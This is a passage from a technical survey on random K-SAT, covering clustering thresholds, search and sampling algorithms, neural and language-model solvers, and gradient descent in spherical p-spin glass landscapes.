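where h is another total, calculated with the weight g(q) = 2(√q + √(1 − q) − 1). Since g is between 83% and 100% of f, h is at most m, and the total weight grows more slowly than the plain count. The count u follows its old rule, u′ = e^(u − c), and grows without limit for every c < 1. The total m does so only for c < 0.871. At the critical value, m approaches 1 and h approaches 0.871, so the constant is the average ratio of g to f in the limiting distribution.

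Between 0.871 and 1, therefore, almost every variable can take either value, but its odds are so lopsided that the weighted total never exceeds 1. The distant values still predict a typical variable with an average error of order 1/(K ln K). The classical calculation found the density at which variables become rigid, but clustering in the sense of reconstruction starts at a lower density. In 2020, Louise Budzynski and Guilhem Semerjian used a heuristic version of this recursion to predict the constant 0.871 for graph colouring, but they left K-SAT open.

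The correction applies to the large-K formula. It does not change the clustering thresholds for K = 3 to 6 in the earlier table, because those came from numerical solutions of the cavity equations.

### A path between two solutions

Wang and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for c below 0.871 that connects two random solutions one flip at a time, passing only through other solutions. The number of flips is proportional to N. The algorithm takes both solutions as input.

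The algorithm first changes one solution into the other in a fixed number of blocks. The assignments in between usually violate some clauses. From each intermediate assignment, the algorithm runs a random walk that changes one variable at a time and keeps every clause that the assignment already satisfied. All the walks use the same random choices, so walks that start close together stay close together.

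The growth of m below 0.871 means that small local changes often flip a variable, so each walk travels far from its starting point. By the end of each walk, most of the clauses violated at the start have at least two true literals. The algorithm repairs the rest with small trees like those above, which turns the endpoint into a solution. It then connects neighbouring solutions through a third solution that both can reach.

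A single connected component therefore contains at least a fraction 1 − 1/N of all solutions. This confirms the physicists' prediction of one dominant region at low density and shows that the smallest possible moves are enough to cross it.

The proof applies only to extremely large K. Its bound is lower than 0.871 by 1/(ln ln K)^(1/16), which drops below 0.1 only when ln ln K exceeds 10¹⁶. The size of this term comes from the method of proof, and the true transition may approach its limit much faster.

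### Shattered but not frozen

For c between 0.961 and 1, the solutions have shattered, yet a typical solution has no rigid variables. Single flips can reverse any one variable after about ln N steps, and can reach every solution within a distance of a small fixed fraction of N. But they cannot reach another region without first violating many clauses.

The random subcube model has no such regime, because a subcube that contains an exponentially small share of the solutions must have frozen variables. In K-SAT, each variable can change, but only together with particular others, and these restrictions are enough to confine the cluster. Semerjian, and Montanari and colleagues, had predicted such clusters, and the theorem proves that they exist. The separation of the two transitions also matters for search algorithms, because *Rigid colourings of hypergraphs and contiguity* (2018) recounts a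 hypothesis that they fail because of rigid variables rather than clustering.

The whitening core of a typical solution is empty in this range, so Wang and colleagues needed another way to show that the regions are separate. They follow a path that starts at a solution and never violates many clauses, and record which forced variables have changed. Among these they define an auxiliary core of changes that depend on one another in loops or through clauses with several changed or unforced variables. The path can leave the region only if this core grows large. At some point along the path, they can then extract a set of changed variables about 6/7 as large as the set of unforced variables. A first-moment count shows that such a set can exist only if many clauses are violated.

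The lower limit, c = ln(34/13) ≈ 0.961, comes from that count. The leading exponent is only about −0.00005, so the argument barely works, and nothing suggests that the solutions change at this value. Shattering could begin anywhere from 0.871 to 0.961, and the giant component could disappear anywhere in the same interval. Reconstruction does not settle where either happens, because it concerns how much information distant values give about a variable, not whether a path connects solutions.

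### Small K

There is still no proof that typical solutions of 3-SAT form clusters at any density. The pair-counting argument does not work for K = 3, and the 2026 theorems require K to be sufficiently large without giving a value. The evidence for clustering is the cavity calculation and the enumeration of formulas with up to 100 variables.

For XORSAT, *The satisfiability threshold and solution space of random uniquely extendable constraint satisfaction* gives a full proof at K = 3, as part of a wider class of problems. Below about 0.818 constraints per variable, any two solutions are connected by a series of steps through other solutions, each changing at most order log N variables. From there to the satisfiability threshold at 0.918, the solutions form exponentially many clusters. Steps of the same size connect the solutions within each cluster, while different clusters are a distance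 proportional to N apart. The linear equations make the proof much easier, because adding the difference between two solutions to any third gives another solution. The surroundings of every solution are therefore identical, whereas in 3-SAT they vary between solutions.

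## How far search and sampling algorithms get

Clustering theorems describe typical solutions, but a search algorithm can return an atypical one. On random 3-SAT and 4-SAT, several algorithms find solutions well beyond the predicted clustering threshold. Algorithms for sampling solutions uniformly at random have been proven to work only below that threshold.

### One solution or a fair sample

A search algorithm succeeds if it outputs any solution, while a sampler must output every solution with nearly the same probability. He, Li and Yang (2026) point out in *Fast Almost-Uniform Sampling of Random k-SAT Solutions* that a search algorithm may keep returning solutions from a small, unusual part of the solution set.

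Clustering obstructs sampling directly. Between α_d and α_cond, a sampler that changes a few variables at a time stays stuck in one cluster, so all its output would come from a vanishing share of the solutions. A search algorithm needs only one solution, which it can find in a single cluster. Local minima with a few violated clauses may still trap it before it reaches a solution, but this obstacle is separate from clustering.

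The algorithmic threshold is the density up to which a given algorithm solves almost all large formulas within a given run time. Measurements of this threshold at small K contradict two conjectures by physicists, who expected clustering to stop search. *Algorithmic thresholds in combinatorial optimization depend on the time scaling* (Angelini, Avila-González and colleagues, 2025) recounts both. The first was that local search would fail above α_d, and the later one moved the limit to α_cond.

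### Repairing one violated clause at a time

WalkSAT starts from a random assignment. While any clause is violated, it picks one of them at random and flips a variable in it, which repairs that clause but may break others. The simplest version also picks the variable at random. *A Better Algorithm for Random k-SAT* (Coja-Oghlan, 2009) reports non-rigorous estimates that put this version's limit near 2^K/K clauses per variable, or only about 2.7 for K = 3. The usual version does much better because it mostly flips the variable that breaks the fewest satisfied clauses.

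Focused Metropolis search uses a noise parameter η to limit flips that raise the energy. It picks a random variable in a random violated clause and accepts the flip if the energy does not rise. If the flip would raise the energy by ΔE, it accepts with probability η^ΔE. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues, 2026) used η = 0.37 for 3-SAT, so the search accepts a flip that adds two violated clauses about 14% of the time.

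In Hayes's formula, (p OR not q) AND (q OR r) AND (not r OR not p), suppose p and r are true and q is false. Only the last clause is violated. Flipping p gives one of the two solutions. Flipping r instead moves the violation to (q OR r), and then flipping q gives the other solution. A barrier separates the two solutions, but a search algorithm only needs to find one of them.

In *Clustering of solutions in hard satisfiability problems*, Ardelius, Aurell and Krishnamurthy report that a similar program, ASAT, solves 3-SAT in average time proportional to N up to at least α = 4.21, which is above the predicted clustering threshold of 3.86. They also used ASAT to look for clusters, by adding clauses one at a time to formulas with 2,000 variables and collecting 40 solutions at each density. The similarity between pairs of solutions varied smoothly until about α = 4.25. At α = 4.3, where some formulas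 of this size still have solutions, pairs agreed either on more than 90% of the variables or on about 60%.

One suggested explanation for why local search works so well on 3-SAT is that no clustering is visible until very close to the satisfiability threshold. But the long-range correlation grows continuously from zero at a clause-to-variable ratio of 3.86, so 40 solutions may be too few to reveal it.

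### Annealing, and why run time matters

Simulated annealing can propose flipping any variable, whether or not it appears in a violated clause. It accepts every flip that does not raise the energy, and accepts a flip that raises it by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T). The temperature T starts high, where barriers hardly matter, and falls to zero in small equal steps, with N proposed flips (one sweep) at each step.

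Annealing would sample solutions uniformly if it cooled slowly enough to stay in equilibrium throughout. Above α_d, cooling that slowly should take exponentially long. Angelini and colleagues found that annealing still reaches solutions beyond α_d, and for small K even beyond α_cond. One proposed explanation is that some valleys have wide entrances at higher energies and lead down to zero energy. A process that has fallen out of equilibrium can follow such a valley down, even if the valley contains a negligible share of all solutions.

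Angelini and colleagues also showed that the threshold depends on how run time grows with N. A fixed number of sweeps takes linear time, and a number proportional to N takes quadratic time. For quadratic and cubic time, they plotted the success rate against α for several values of N. In each case the curves cross at one density, below which larger formulas are easier to solve and above which they are harder. This density differs between quadratic and cubic time, so a threshold is informative only if the allowed run time is stated with it.

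Focused search shows a similar effect. In linear time it solves 4-SAT up to about 9.55 clauses per variable. With 100N steps of N attempted flips each, Skenderi and colleagues put its threshold at about 9.8, roughly two-thirds of the way from 9.55 to the satisfiability threshold of 9.931. The two figures come from different studies, so the gain is approximate.

### Setting variables with surveys

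Mézard, Parisi and Zecchina turned survey propagation into a search algorithm in 2002. Survey-inspired decimation builds up an assignment by repeating three steps:

1. Iterate the survey propagation equations on the current formula until they settle.
2. For each variable, estimate the fraction of clusters that force it to be true and the fraction that force it to be false.
3. Set the variables whose better value eliminates the smallest share of clusters, and simplify the formula.

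When all the surveys have fallen to zero, the remaining formula is usually easy, and WalkSAT finishes it.

Setting a variable to true eliminates the clusters in which it is forced to be false. In the update worked out earlier, the variable was forced true with probability 7/19 and forced false with probability 3/19. Setting it to true therefore keeps 16/19 of the clusters (84%), while setting it to false keeps 12/19 (63%).

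The 2002 version solved 3-SAT formulas with 10^5 variables up to a density of about 4.2. Parisi's *A backtracking survey propagation algorithm for K-satisfiability* reports a limit of about 4.252 with 10^6 variables and proposes a way to reach higher densities. Decimation sets each variable once, but a choice that looked safe can become a bad one after neighbouring variables are set. Backtracking survey propagation can release such a variable and set it again later.

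Marino, Parisi and Ricci-Tersenghi (2015) tested this on a large scale in *The Backtracking Survey Propagation Algorithm for Solving Random K-SAT Problems*. Each step either sets or releases 0.1% of the variables. After a variable is set, the surveys arriving at it still show which value its neighbours favour, so the algorithm releases the variables whose current values have the weakest support. With nine releases for every ten assignments, the algorithm sets each variable about ten times on average. This makes it ten times slower than it would be without releases, but the run time still grows no faster than N log N.

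For 4-SAT they ran 100 formulas at each density, with 5,000 and with 50,000 variables. The success rate rose with N, so it was a poor guide to the limit for large formulas. They therefore measured the complexity per remaining variable just before the surveys fell to zero, since runs fail when the complexity runs out. It hardly depended on N and fell almost linearly with density, reaching zero at about 9.9 with backtracking and 9.83 without. The 9.9 figure is an extrapolation, and they found no solutions above 9.883.

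The same extrapolation for 3-SAT gives 4.268, which is slightly too high, since Achlioptas and Vorobyev later proved that the satisfiability threshold is at most 4.26678. The data support the claim that backtracking gets very close to the threshold, but they can't show that it works throughout the satisfiable range.

| Method | Run time | 3-SAT | 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm with a proof | – | 3.52 | 5.54 |
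| Belief propagation decimation | near linear | – | 9.05 |
| Simulated annealing | N² | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | N | – | 9.55 |
| Focused Metropolis search | N² | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Survey-inspired decimation | N log N | 4.252 | 9.73 to 9.83 |
| Backtracking survey propagation | N log N | close to 4.267 | about 9.9 |
| Predicted satisfiability threshold | – | 4.267 | 9.931 |

Belief propagation decimation works like survey propagation decimation, but it estimates how often a variable is true across all solutions rather than how often clusters of solutions force its value. The proved limits are far below the measured ones because the proofs cover only simple algorithms that rarely or never revise a choice.

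Backtracking helps above the satisfiability threshold too, where the aim is to violate as few clauses as possible. In *Minimizing energy below the glass thresholds*, survey propagation with backtracking can reach energies lower than the one where WalkSAT stalls.

### Frozen clusters as the limit of search

Freezing might stop these solvers if clustering does not. Marino and colleagues cite a proof that if a cluster has any frozen variables, at least a fraction (αe²)^(−1/(K−2)) of all its variables must be frozen. For 3-SAT near the threshold this is about 3%, or 32,000 variables in a million. To find a solution in such a cluster, a solver has to set all of the frozen variables correctly. If it set each one correctly with probability 99.9%, independently, it would succeed less than once in 10^13 attempts. This suggests that fast solvers find only unfrozen solutions, and that they stop working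 when none are left.

The main evidence in 3-SAT comes from whitening, a procedure that marks variables with stars until only any frozen core is left unmarked. Marino and colleagues applied it to every solution that backtracking had found for formulas with a million variables. It starred every variable each time, so none of the solutions had a frozen core. The surveys predict frozen variables in the most common clusters at these densities, so the solver was not sampling clusters evenly.

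This is weaker support than it looks. Marino and colleagues estimate that typical solutions of 3-SAT become frozen only at α = 4.2635. At 4.262, one of the densities they examined, most solutions are still unfrozen, so a solver that didn't favor unfrozen solutions would usually return one anyway. A stronger test would use densities above the freezing point of typical solutions, where unfrozen ones are rare. In 3-SAT, these densities make up less than 0.1% of the satisfiable range. In 4-SAT, they run from 9.883 to 9.931, where the extrapolation predicts some success but no run succeeded. Nobody knows where in that range the last unfrozen solutions disappear. Better evidence comes from other constraint problems, in which solvers have found unfrozen solutions even though most solutions were frozen.

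Ardelius and Zdeborová used formulas with at most 100 variables to estimate that the last unfrozen solutions in 3-SAT disappear at a clause-to-variable ratio of 4.254 ± 0.009. Backtracking later found unfrozen solutions beyond 4.254 in formulas 10,000 times larger, so the true value is probably near the top of that error range or above it.

Frozen solutions are not always hard to find. In XORSAT, clusters have frozen variables as soon as they form, yet Gaussian elimination solves the linear equations in polynomial time. The proposal can therefore apply only to algorithms that don't exploit such structure.

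Unfrozen solutions may also exist where no known algorithm can find them. Braunstein and colleagues estimated that for large K, unfrozen solutions exist up to about half the satisfiability threshold, while the best proven algorithm works only up to a density lower by a factor that grows with K. Freezing may well set an upper limit for solvers of this kind, but a formula with unfrozen solutions can still be hard.

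### Fix and the gap at large K

That algorithm is Fix, which Coja-Oghlan published in 2009. For large K it finds a solution of almost every random formula up to a density of

(1 − ε_K) 2^K ln K / K

where ε_K tends to zero as K grows. The run time is of order (N + M)^(3/2). The best earlier proof had reached about 1.817 × 2^K/K.

Fix starts with every variable set to true, which violates the clauses whose literals are all negated, a fraction 2^(−K) of the total. Like WalkSAT, it repairs each violated clause by flipping one of the clause's variables. It looks for a variable that it can flip without violating another clause.

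A short calculation shows why this works up to about 2^K ln K/K. A variable is safe to flip if it does not supply the only true literal in any clause. At the start, the number of clauses in which it does so is roughly Poisson with mean λ = αK/2^K, so the flip is safe with probability e^(−λ). A violated clause contains K variables, of which about Ke^(−λ) are safe to flip. This number falls to one when λ = ln K, or α = 2^K ln K/K, the density in the theorem. For K = 10, the estimate gives 3.2 safe flips per violated clause at α = 118, one at 236 and only 0.1 at 472. The proof takes much more care because each flip changes which later flips are safe.

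The greedy first phase of the Fix algorithm leaves a few clauses unsatisfied. *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials* (2021) describes a second phase, in which Fix allows at most a K^(−12) fraction of the variables to be reassigned. The clauses that depend on these variables behave like a very sparse 3-SAT formula, and a maximum-flow algorithm solves this remaining problem.

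Solutions exist up to a density of about 2^K ln 2, which is K ln 2/ln K times the limit of Fix. This factor is 4.6 for K = 20 and 15 for K = 100, so the narrow gaps at K = 3 and 4 are a poor guide to large K. The limit of Fix also matches, to leading order, the density at which typical solutions cluster and freeze. Many researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can exceed this density to leading order, and broad classes of algorithms provably fail at or below a constant multiple of it.

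### Sampling up to 2^K/poly(K)

The first sampling and counting results for exponentially large densities came much later. According to He and colleagues, the density limit rose from 2^(K/300)/K³ in 2021 to 2^(K/3) divided by a power of K, and then to 2^K divided by a power of K in 2025. The 2025 algorithm, by Chen, Lonkar, Wang, Yang and Yin, runs in time polynomial in N for any fixed K and α, but the exponent grows with both, and α is itself exponential in K.

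He and colleagues removed this dependence in 2026. For K ≥ 2^20 and α ≤ 2^K/K^16, their algorithm runs in expected time about N^(2+η), where η is at most 2^(16−K). Its output distribution can be brought within any chosen inverse power of N of uniform. ChatGPT suggested the main approach, and the researchers verified and refined the proofs.

The main difficulty is that a few variables appear in unusually many clauses. The algorithm collects these variables, and those they strongly influence, into a core. Almost every formula has a core that splits into pieces of at most log₂ N variables. The sampler then works as follows:

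- It repeatedly picks one piece of the core and redraws its values, with the rest of the core fixed. Values that leave more ways to complete the solution must come up more often.
- It gets these probabilities from an inner sampler for the variables outside the core, so it never has to count the completions.
- After enough updates, the inner sampler draws the remaining variables once more, which completes the solution.

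The inner sampler draws values, finds violated clauses, and repairs connected groups of them while keeping the distribution nearly correct. Earlier versions required a density below about 2^(K/2). He et al. got past that limit by using the fact that clauses in a random formula rarely overlap heavily.

The limit now has the same exponential factor as the satisfiability threshold, but the power of K makes it much lower. At K = 2^20, the smallest value the theorem covers, 2^K/K^16 is more than 10^91 times lower than the clustering density. The theorem is consistent with the expectation that sampling becomes hard at clustering, but its limit is far too low to test it. Wang and colleagues' proof that single flips connect almost all solutions does not settle whether sampling becomes hard there either, because it does not show that a random walk would spread evenly over the solutions in a reasonable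 time.

### Learned solvers

Graph neural networks pass messages along the edges of a factor graph, as survey propagation does, but they learn the update rules from examples. Skenderi and colleagues compared two of them, NeuroSAT and QuerySAT, with classical solvers. They drew formulas with 16 to 256 variables, at densities from 3 to 5 for 3-SAT and from 8 to 10 for 4-SAT. The test sets contained 42,000 and 21,000 formulas. They also used formulas with up to 16,384 variables to estimate thresholds for large N.

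Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, later tested a much smaller network, with 65,000 parameters, on the formulas with up to 256 variables. In a procedure that resembles decimation with restarts, their network fixes the values of some variables, takes the partial assignment as its next input, and starts again if the fixed values conflict.

| Solver | 3-SAT solved, N ≤ 256 | 4-SAT solved, N ≤ 256 | 3-SAT threshold | 4-SAT threshold |
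|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT | 84.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 | at most 8.1 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Network of Salvatori and colleagues | 95.6% | 72.9% | – | – |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 9.8 |

The percentages cover only formulas that at least one solver in the benchmark had solved. Most of those solutions came from very long runs of focused search, which may favour that method slightly. The scores also average over all densities, including many where 3-SAT is easy. The gap is clearer in 4-SAT.

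The networks perform worse as formulas grow beyond the sizes they trained on, even when the number of message-passing rounds grows with N. They are also slow. On 4-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables at α = 9.4, QuerySAT took 323 seconds on average, compared with 3.8 for focused search. On another benchmark, Salvatori and colleagues trained on formulas with 40 to 200 variables and tested on formulas with 200 to 300. Their best version solved 45% of the larger 3-SAT formulas by choosing among 64 attempts, while NeuroSAT solved 11%.

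Tests of language models have used much smaller formulas. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3-SAT problems with at most 10 variables. Most models' accuracy fell to about 10% in the hard region near the threshold, though DeepSeek R1 did much better. *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning* (2026) trained a model on formulas with 8 to 20 variables.

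Accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well language models judge satisfiability, because a model that calls every formula satisfiable is nearly always right at low density. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) therefore paired unsatisfiable formulas at densities from 3.5 to 4.0 with satisfiable ones made by a single small edit, such as negating a literal. A model scored only if it classified both formulas in a pair correctly, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. GPT-5 scored 79% with 25 variables and 35% with 50, where only about a fifth of its runs finished in time. Most other models scored below 20% with 25 or more variables. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so we can't infer from these scores how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

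## Why descent gets stuck in smooth random landscapes

The energy of a K-SAT formula changes in steps because each variable has only two values. The spherical p-spin model uses continuous variables, so its energy is smooth, and physicists can use its slopes and curvatures to calculate where a downhill search will end. In the simplest version, the search approaches a specific energy above the minimum, where almost no downhill directions remain. This result became the standard account of glassy landscapes, and researchers have also applied it to neural network training. Work since 2019 has shown that parts of this account hold only for the simplest version.

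### A random polynomial on a sphere

The model has N real variables with Σ sᵢ² = N, so a configuration is a point on a sphere of radius √N. The energy is a polynomial of degree p with random coefficients:

E(s) = N^(−(p−1)/2) Σ J(i₁,…,i_p) s(i₁)⋯s(i_p)

The sum runs over all choices of p indices, and the J are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The energies at two points with overlap q have correlation q^p. For p = 3, the correlation is 0.73 at an overlap of 0.9 and 0.125 at an overlap of 0.5.

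A pure model has a single value of p, and a mixed model sums terms with different values of p. Subag (2026) notes in *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* that mixed models include essentially every Gaussian random function on the sphere whose correlations are the same function of the overlap in every dimension.

The case p = 2 is easy. The energy is a quadratic form, and its critical points, where the slope along the sphere is zero, are the 2N eigenvectors of a random matrix. Only two are minima, and both have the lowest possible energy. For p = 3, the expected number of critical points is about 2^(N/2).

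### Counting critical points by energy

The Kac–Rice formula, which dates from the 1940s, turns this count into an integral. In one dimension, the number of zeros of a function g is

∫ δ(g(x)) |g′(x)| dx

where δ is an infinitely narrow spike of unit area. A steep crossing passes through the spike quickly and contributes an area of only 1/|g′|, so the factor |g′| makes every crossing count once. To count critical points, replace g by the gradient of the energy and |g′| by the absolute determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. All points on the sphere are statistically alike, so the expected number of critical points is the area of the sphere times the average of the integrand at one point.

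Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, evaluated this average with random matrix theory. At a critical point with energy Nu, the Hessian is a random symmetric matrix plus a constant. The eigenvalues of the random part fill the interval from −2√(p(p−1)) to 2√(p(p−1)), with a density shaped like a semicircle. The constant comes from the curvature of the sphere. A path along the sphere bends towards the centre, and moving towards the centre brings the energy closer to zero. If u is negative, this adds p|u| to the curvature in every direction. The whole semicircle lies above zero, and the point is typically a minimum, if

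p|u| > 2√(p(p−1)), or u < −2√((p−1)/p)

The value −2√((p−1)/p) is the threshold energy, about −1.633 for p = 3. Between the threshold and zero, the expected number of critical points near energy Nu is about

exp{N [½ ln(p−1) − (p−2)u²/(4(p−1))]}

For p = 3 these formulas give the following values.

| Energy per variable | Expected number of critical points | Descending directions at a typical one |
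|---|---|---|
| 0 | e^(0.347N) | 50% |
| −1 | e^(0.222N) | 14% |
| −1.5 | e^(0.065N) | 1.4% |
| −1.6 | e^(0.027N) | 0.17% |
| −1.633 (threshold) | e^(0.013N) | a vanishing fraction |
| −1.645 | e^(0.007N) | none |
| −1.657 (minimum) | no longer exponential | none |

Below the threshold, a saddle must have at least one eigenvalue far outside the semicircle. Each such eigenvalue multiplies the expected number of saddles by e^(−N·I(u)), where I(u) is zero at the threshold and grows as the energy falls. At u = −1.645, I(u) is about 0.0012. With 10,000 variables, minima at this energy outnumber saddles with one descending direction by more than 100,000 to one.

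For a critical point above the threshold to be a minimum, a positive fraction of the Hessian's N eigenvalues would have to move from their typical positions, which has a probability of order e^(−cN²) for some c > 0. The number of critical points is only exponential in N, so almost certainly none above the threshold is a minimum.

Auffinger and colleagues also found that critical points near the bottom of the landscape are layered by their number of descending directions. For p = 3, every critical point with energy between −1.657N and about −1.653N is a minimum, and saddles with one descending direction appear only above that range. Any path from the lowest minimum to another minimum must therefore climb by at least 0.004N.

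In K-SAT, rare formulas inflate the average number of solutions. In the pure p-spin model, by contrast, the typical number of critical points grows at the same rate as the average, according to *Optimization of random high-dimensional functions* (2022). Subag showed that at low temperature, the Gibbs distribution of a pure model concentrates on thin bands around the few deepest critical points, which are nearly orthogonal to one another. These bands are the valleys of one-step replica symmetry breaking.

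### Ageing at the threshold

In a quench, the system starts at a random configuration, which corresponds to infinite temperature, and the temperature then drops abruptly to a low value. The variables follow

dsᵢ/dt = −∂E/∂sᵢ − μ(t) sᵢ + thermal noise

where μ(t) keeps the configuration on the sphere. At zero temperature there is no noise, and the equation describes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

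Cugliandolo and Kurchan, in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*, solved the long-time behaviour of the pure model in 1993. They took N to infinity first and looked at long times afterwards, so the system never has time to cross barriers that grow with N. Their main quantity is the two-time correlation

C(t_w + τ, t_w) = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ(t_w + τ) sᵢ(t_w)

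The two-time correlation is the overlap between the configuration at age t_w and the configuration a time τ later. In equilibrium it depends only on τ. The system ages if the correlation keeps depending on t_w, however large t_w becomes.

The solution has two stages. While τ is much shorter than t_w, the correlation falls from 1 to a plateau q and depends only on τ, as it would in equilibrium. Once τ is comparable to t_w, it follows

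C = q [t_w/(t_w + τ)]^ν

with an exponent ν between 0 and 1. A system of age 100 takes another 100 units of time to fall from q to q/2^ν, while a system of age 10,000 takes another 10,000. The motion keeps slowing down, but the correlation with any earlier configuration eventually reaches zero. Physicists call this weak ergodicity breaking.

Over the same period, at low temperature, the energy approaches the threshold. The critical-point counts suggest why the descent slows there. At an energy ε above the threshold, the strongest downward curvature at a typical critical point is pε. For p = 3, a small displacement in that direction takes about 23 time units to double at ε = 0.01 and 230 at ε = 0.001. The system can always find a downward direction, but these directions become fewer and flatter as it nears the threshold.

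The gap between the threshold and the minimum energy depends on p. For p = 3, the threshold is within 1.5% of the minimum. For p = 10, the threshold is −1.897 and the minimum is −2.135, a gap of 11%.

Sellke (2023), in *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics*, proved the prediction for low but nonzero temperatures. From any starting point, the dynamics gets within a chosen distance of the threshold in a time that doesn't depend on N. Near a saddle, noise displaces the system slightly along the descending directions. These displacements grow exponentially and lower the energy by more than noise raises it elsewhere. If the starting point doesn't depend on the couplings, the system stays above the threshold for any fixed time. The proof doesn't cover gradient flow, because its bound on the running time, converted to gradient-flow time, grows without limit as the temperature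 goes to zero.

### Mixed models can remember where they started

In a pure model, the energy of a critical point determines the position of the semicircle, so marginal minima, where the semicircle just touches zero, exist only at the threshold energy. In a mixed model, they can exist over a range of energies.

*Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape* (Folena, Franz and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2019) studied an equal mixture of p = 3 and p = 4. If the two parts contribute u₃ and u₄ to the energy per variable, the sphere's curvature adds 3|u₃| + 4|u₄| to the energy's curvature in every direction, and a point is marginal when this sum equals 6. A marginal minimum at energy −1.65 has u₃ = −0.60 and u₄ = −1.05, while one at −1.71 has u₃ = −0.84 and u₄ = −0.87. The Kac–Rice formula gives an average number of marginal minima that is exponentially large at every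 energy from about −1.716 to −1.644 and highest near −1.68. In this mixture, the threshold, at −1.690, is only the energy at which marginal points outnumber all other critical points of the same energy.

Folena and colleagues numerically integrated the equations for infinite N, starting the system in equilibrium at some temperature and then quenching it to zero. From starting temperatures above about 1, the energy approached −1.690, and the remaining excess shrank roughly as t^(−0.66), so getting ten times closer takes about 33 times as long. From temperatures just above 0.805, the dynamical transition temperature, the energy fell below the threshold, and the system still approached marginal minima. Below the transition temperature, the system can no longer reach equilibrium in a time independent of N. This temperature plays the same role as the clustering threshold in K-SAT.

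In the pure model with p = 3, every quench from above the dynamical transition led to the same energy, so cooling slowly before the quench would not help. It does help in the mixture, which agrees better with practical experience of simulated annealing. The pure model is therefore a poor guide to how much slow cooling can achieve.

The runs of Folena and colleagues ended at a time of about 2,500, too early to show whether the system forgets its starting point. In *Strong ergodicity breaking in dynamical mean-field equations for mixed p-spin glasses*, Citro and Ricci-Tersenghi (2025) reached times of about a million by using a coarser grid where the correlation varies slowly. When the system started 0.1% above the dynamical transition, its correlation with the initial configuration levelled off at 0.658, but only after a time of about 10,000. The system still ages, but inside a region that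 shrinks with time. This behaviour, called strong ergodicity breaking, contradicts an assumption behind the 1993 solution.

In *Numerical renormalization of glassy dynamics*, Lang, Sachdev and Diehl (2025) located the temperature at which this memory appears. It is 3.8% above the dynamical transition for an equal mixture of p = 3 and p = 4, where an earlier approximate estimate gave 13%, and 25% above for an equal mixture of p = 3 and p = 9. When the system starts from a higher temperature than this, it loses memory of its initial configuration and its energy tends to the threshold.

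### Which marginal minima descent reaches

All these quenches from above the dynamical transition approach marginal minima, although stable minima are also plentiful. Kent-Dobias (2024), in *Algorithm-independent bounds on complex optimization through the statistics of marginal optima*, notes that the same holds for many other models and algorithms. One exception is XORSAT, where linear algebra can find stable solutions. Flat directions may make marginal minima easier to find by enlarging their basins of attraction, but this is only an intuition.

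Kent-Dobias used the pattern to predict how well algorithms perform. If algorithms stop only at marginal minima, their final energies must lie in the range where such minima exist. In a test on sums of squared random functions with up to 2,048 variables, gradient descent and a message-passing algorithm both ended within the predicted range. The range was often much wider than the difference between the algorithms, so it is of little use for predicting which marginal minima a particular algorithm will reach.

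For gradient flow from a random start, Lang, Citro and colleagues (2026), in *Aging Phase Diagram and Exact Asymptotic Energies of Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses*, derived the final energy for any mixture of two terms. They compared it with

E_alg = −∫₀¹ √f″(q) dq

where f(q) is the correlation between the energies of two configurations with overlap q. This is the lowest energy per variable that any known polynomial-time algorithm reaches, and a broad class of algorithms provably cannot beat it when every p is even. In a pure model, E_alg equals the threshold energy. For the equal mixture of p = 3 and p = 4, gradient flow ends at −1.690 and E_alg is −1.700, so better algorithms can improve on it slightly. A gap of this kind exists in every mixture of two terms with p ≥ 3.

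In mixtures that include p = 2, however, gradient flow reaches E_alg when the weight of the p = 2 term in f is large enough. With p = 4 as the other term, this happens above a weight of 92.3%. The relaxation then has a continuous range of time scales instead of the single ageing scale of the pure model.

The 2026 calculation also removed a contradiction. The older threshold formula gives an energy below E_alg for mixtures of p = 2 and p = 9 with a p = 2 weight above about 65%. Lang, Citro and colleagues found that the formula's single-time-scale solution is unstable there, and that a solution with more time scales has a higher energy.

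Their derivation assumes a hierarchical relation between time scales, equilibrium within each of them, and that the highest-energy solution is the right one where several are stable, so it isn't a proof. The results of numerical integration for two mixtures moved towards the predictions, but very slowly.

The same slowness makes it hard to tell whether a system forgets a random start. *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (2023) followed mixed models to a time of 1,500 and found signs of lasting memory. In the solutions of Lang, Citro and colleagues, all memory eventually disappears, although they did not assume that it would. A time of 1,500 is probably too short to settle the matter, because the correlation in Citro and Ricci-Tersenghi's runs levelled off only at a time of around 10,000. The question is less clear for two-valued spins, because *Strong ergodicity breaking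 in aging of mean field spin glasses* (2019) reports confinement in simulations with more than 2^64 spin updates.

### Reaching the minimum under full replica symmetry breaking

An algorithm that reaches E_alg on the sphere starts at the centre rather than at a random point on the surface. It takes many small steps outward, each at a right angle to its current position, until it arrives at the surface. Montanari credits the result to Eliran Subag.

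A short calculation gives the final energy. Suppose the current position has squared length qN. The curvatures in the directions at right angles to it fill the interval from −2√f″(q) to 2√f″(q). The path does not have to follow a sphere, so there is no upward shift. A step of squared length δN along the most negative curvature changes the energy by

½ · δN · (−2√f″(q)) = −δN √f″(q)

The algorithm can step either way along that direction, so it can choose the way in which the slope doesn't raise the energy. After 1/δ steps, the position is on the sphere and the energy per variable is close to −∫₀¹ √f″(q) dq.

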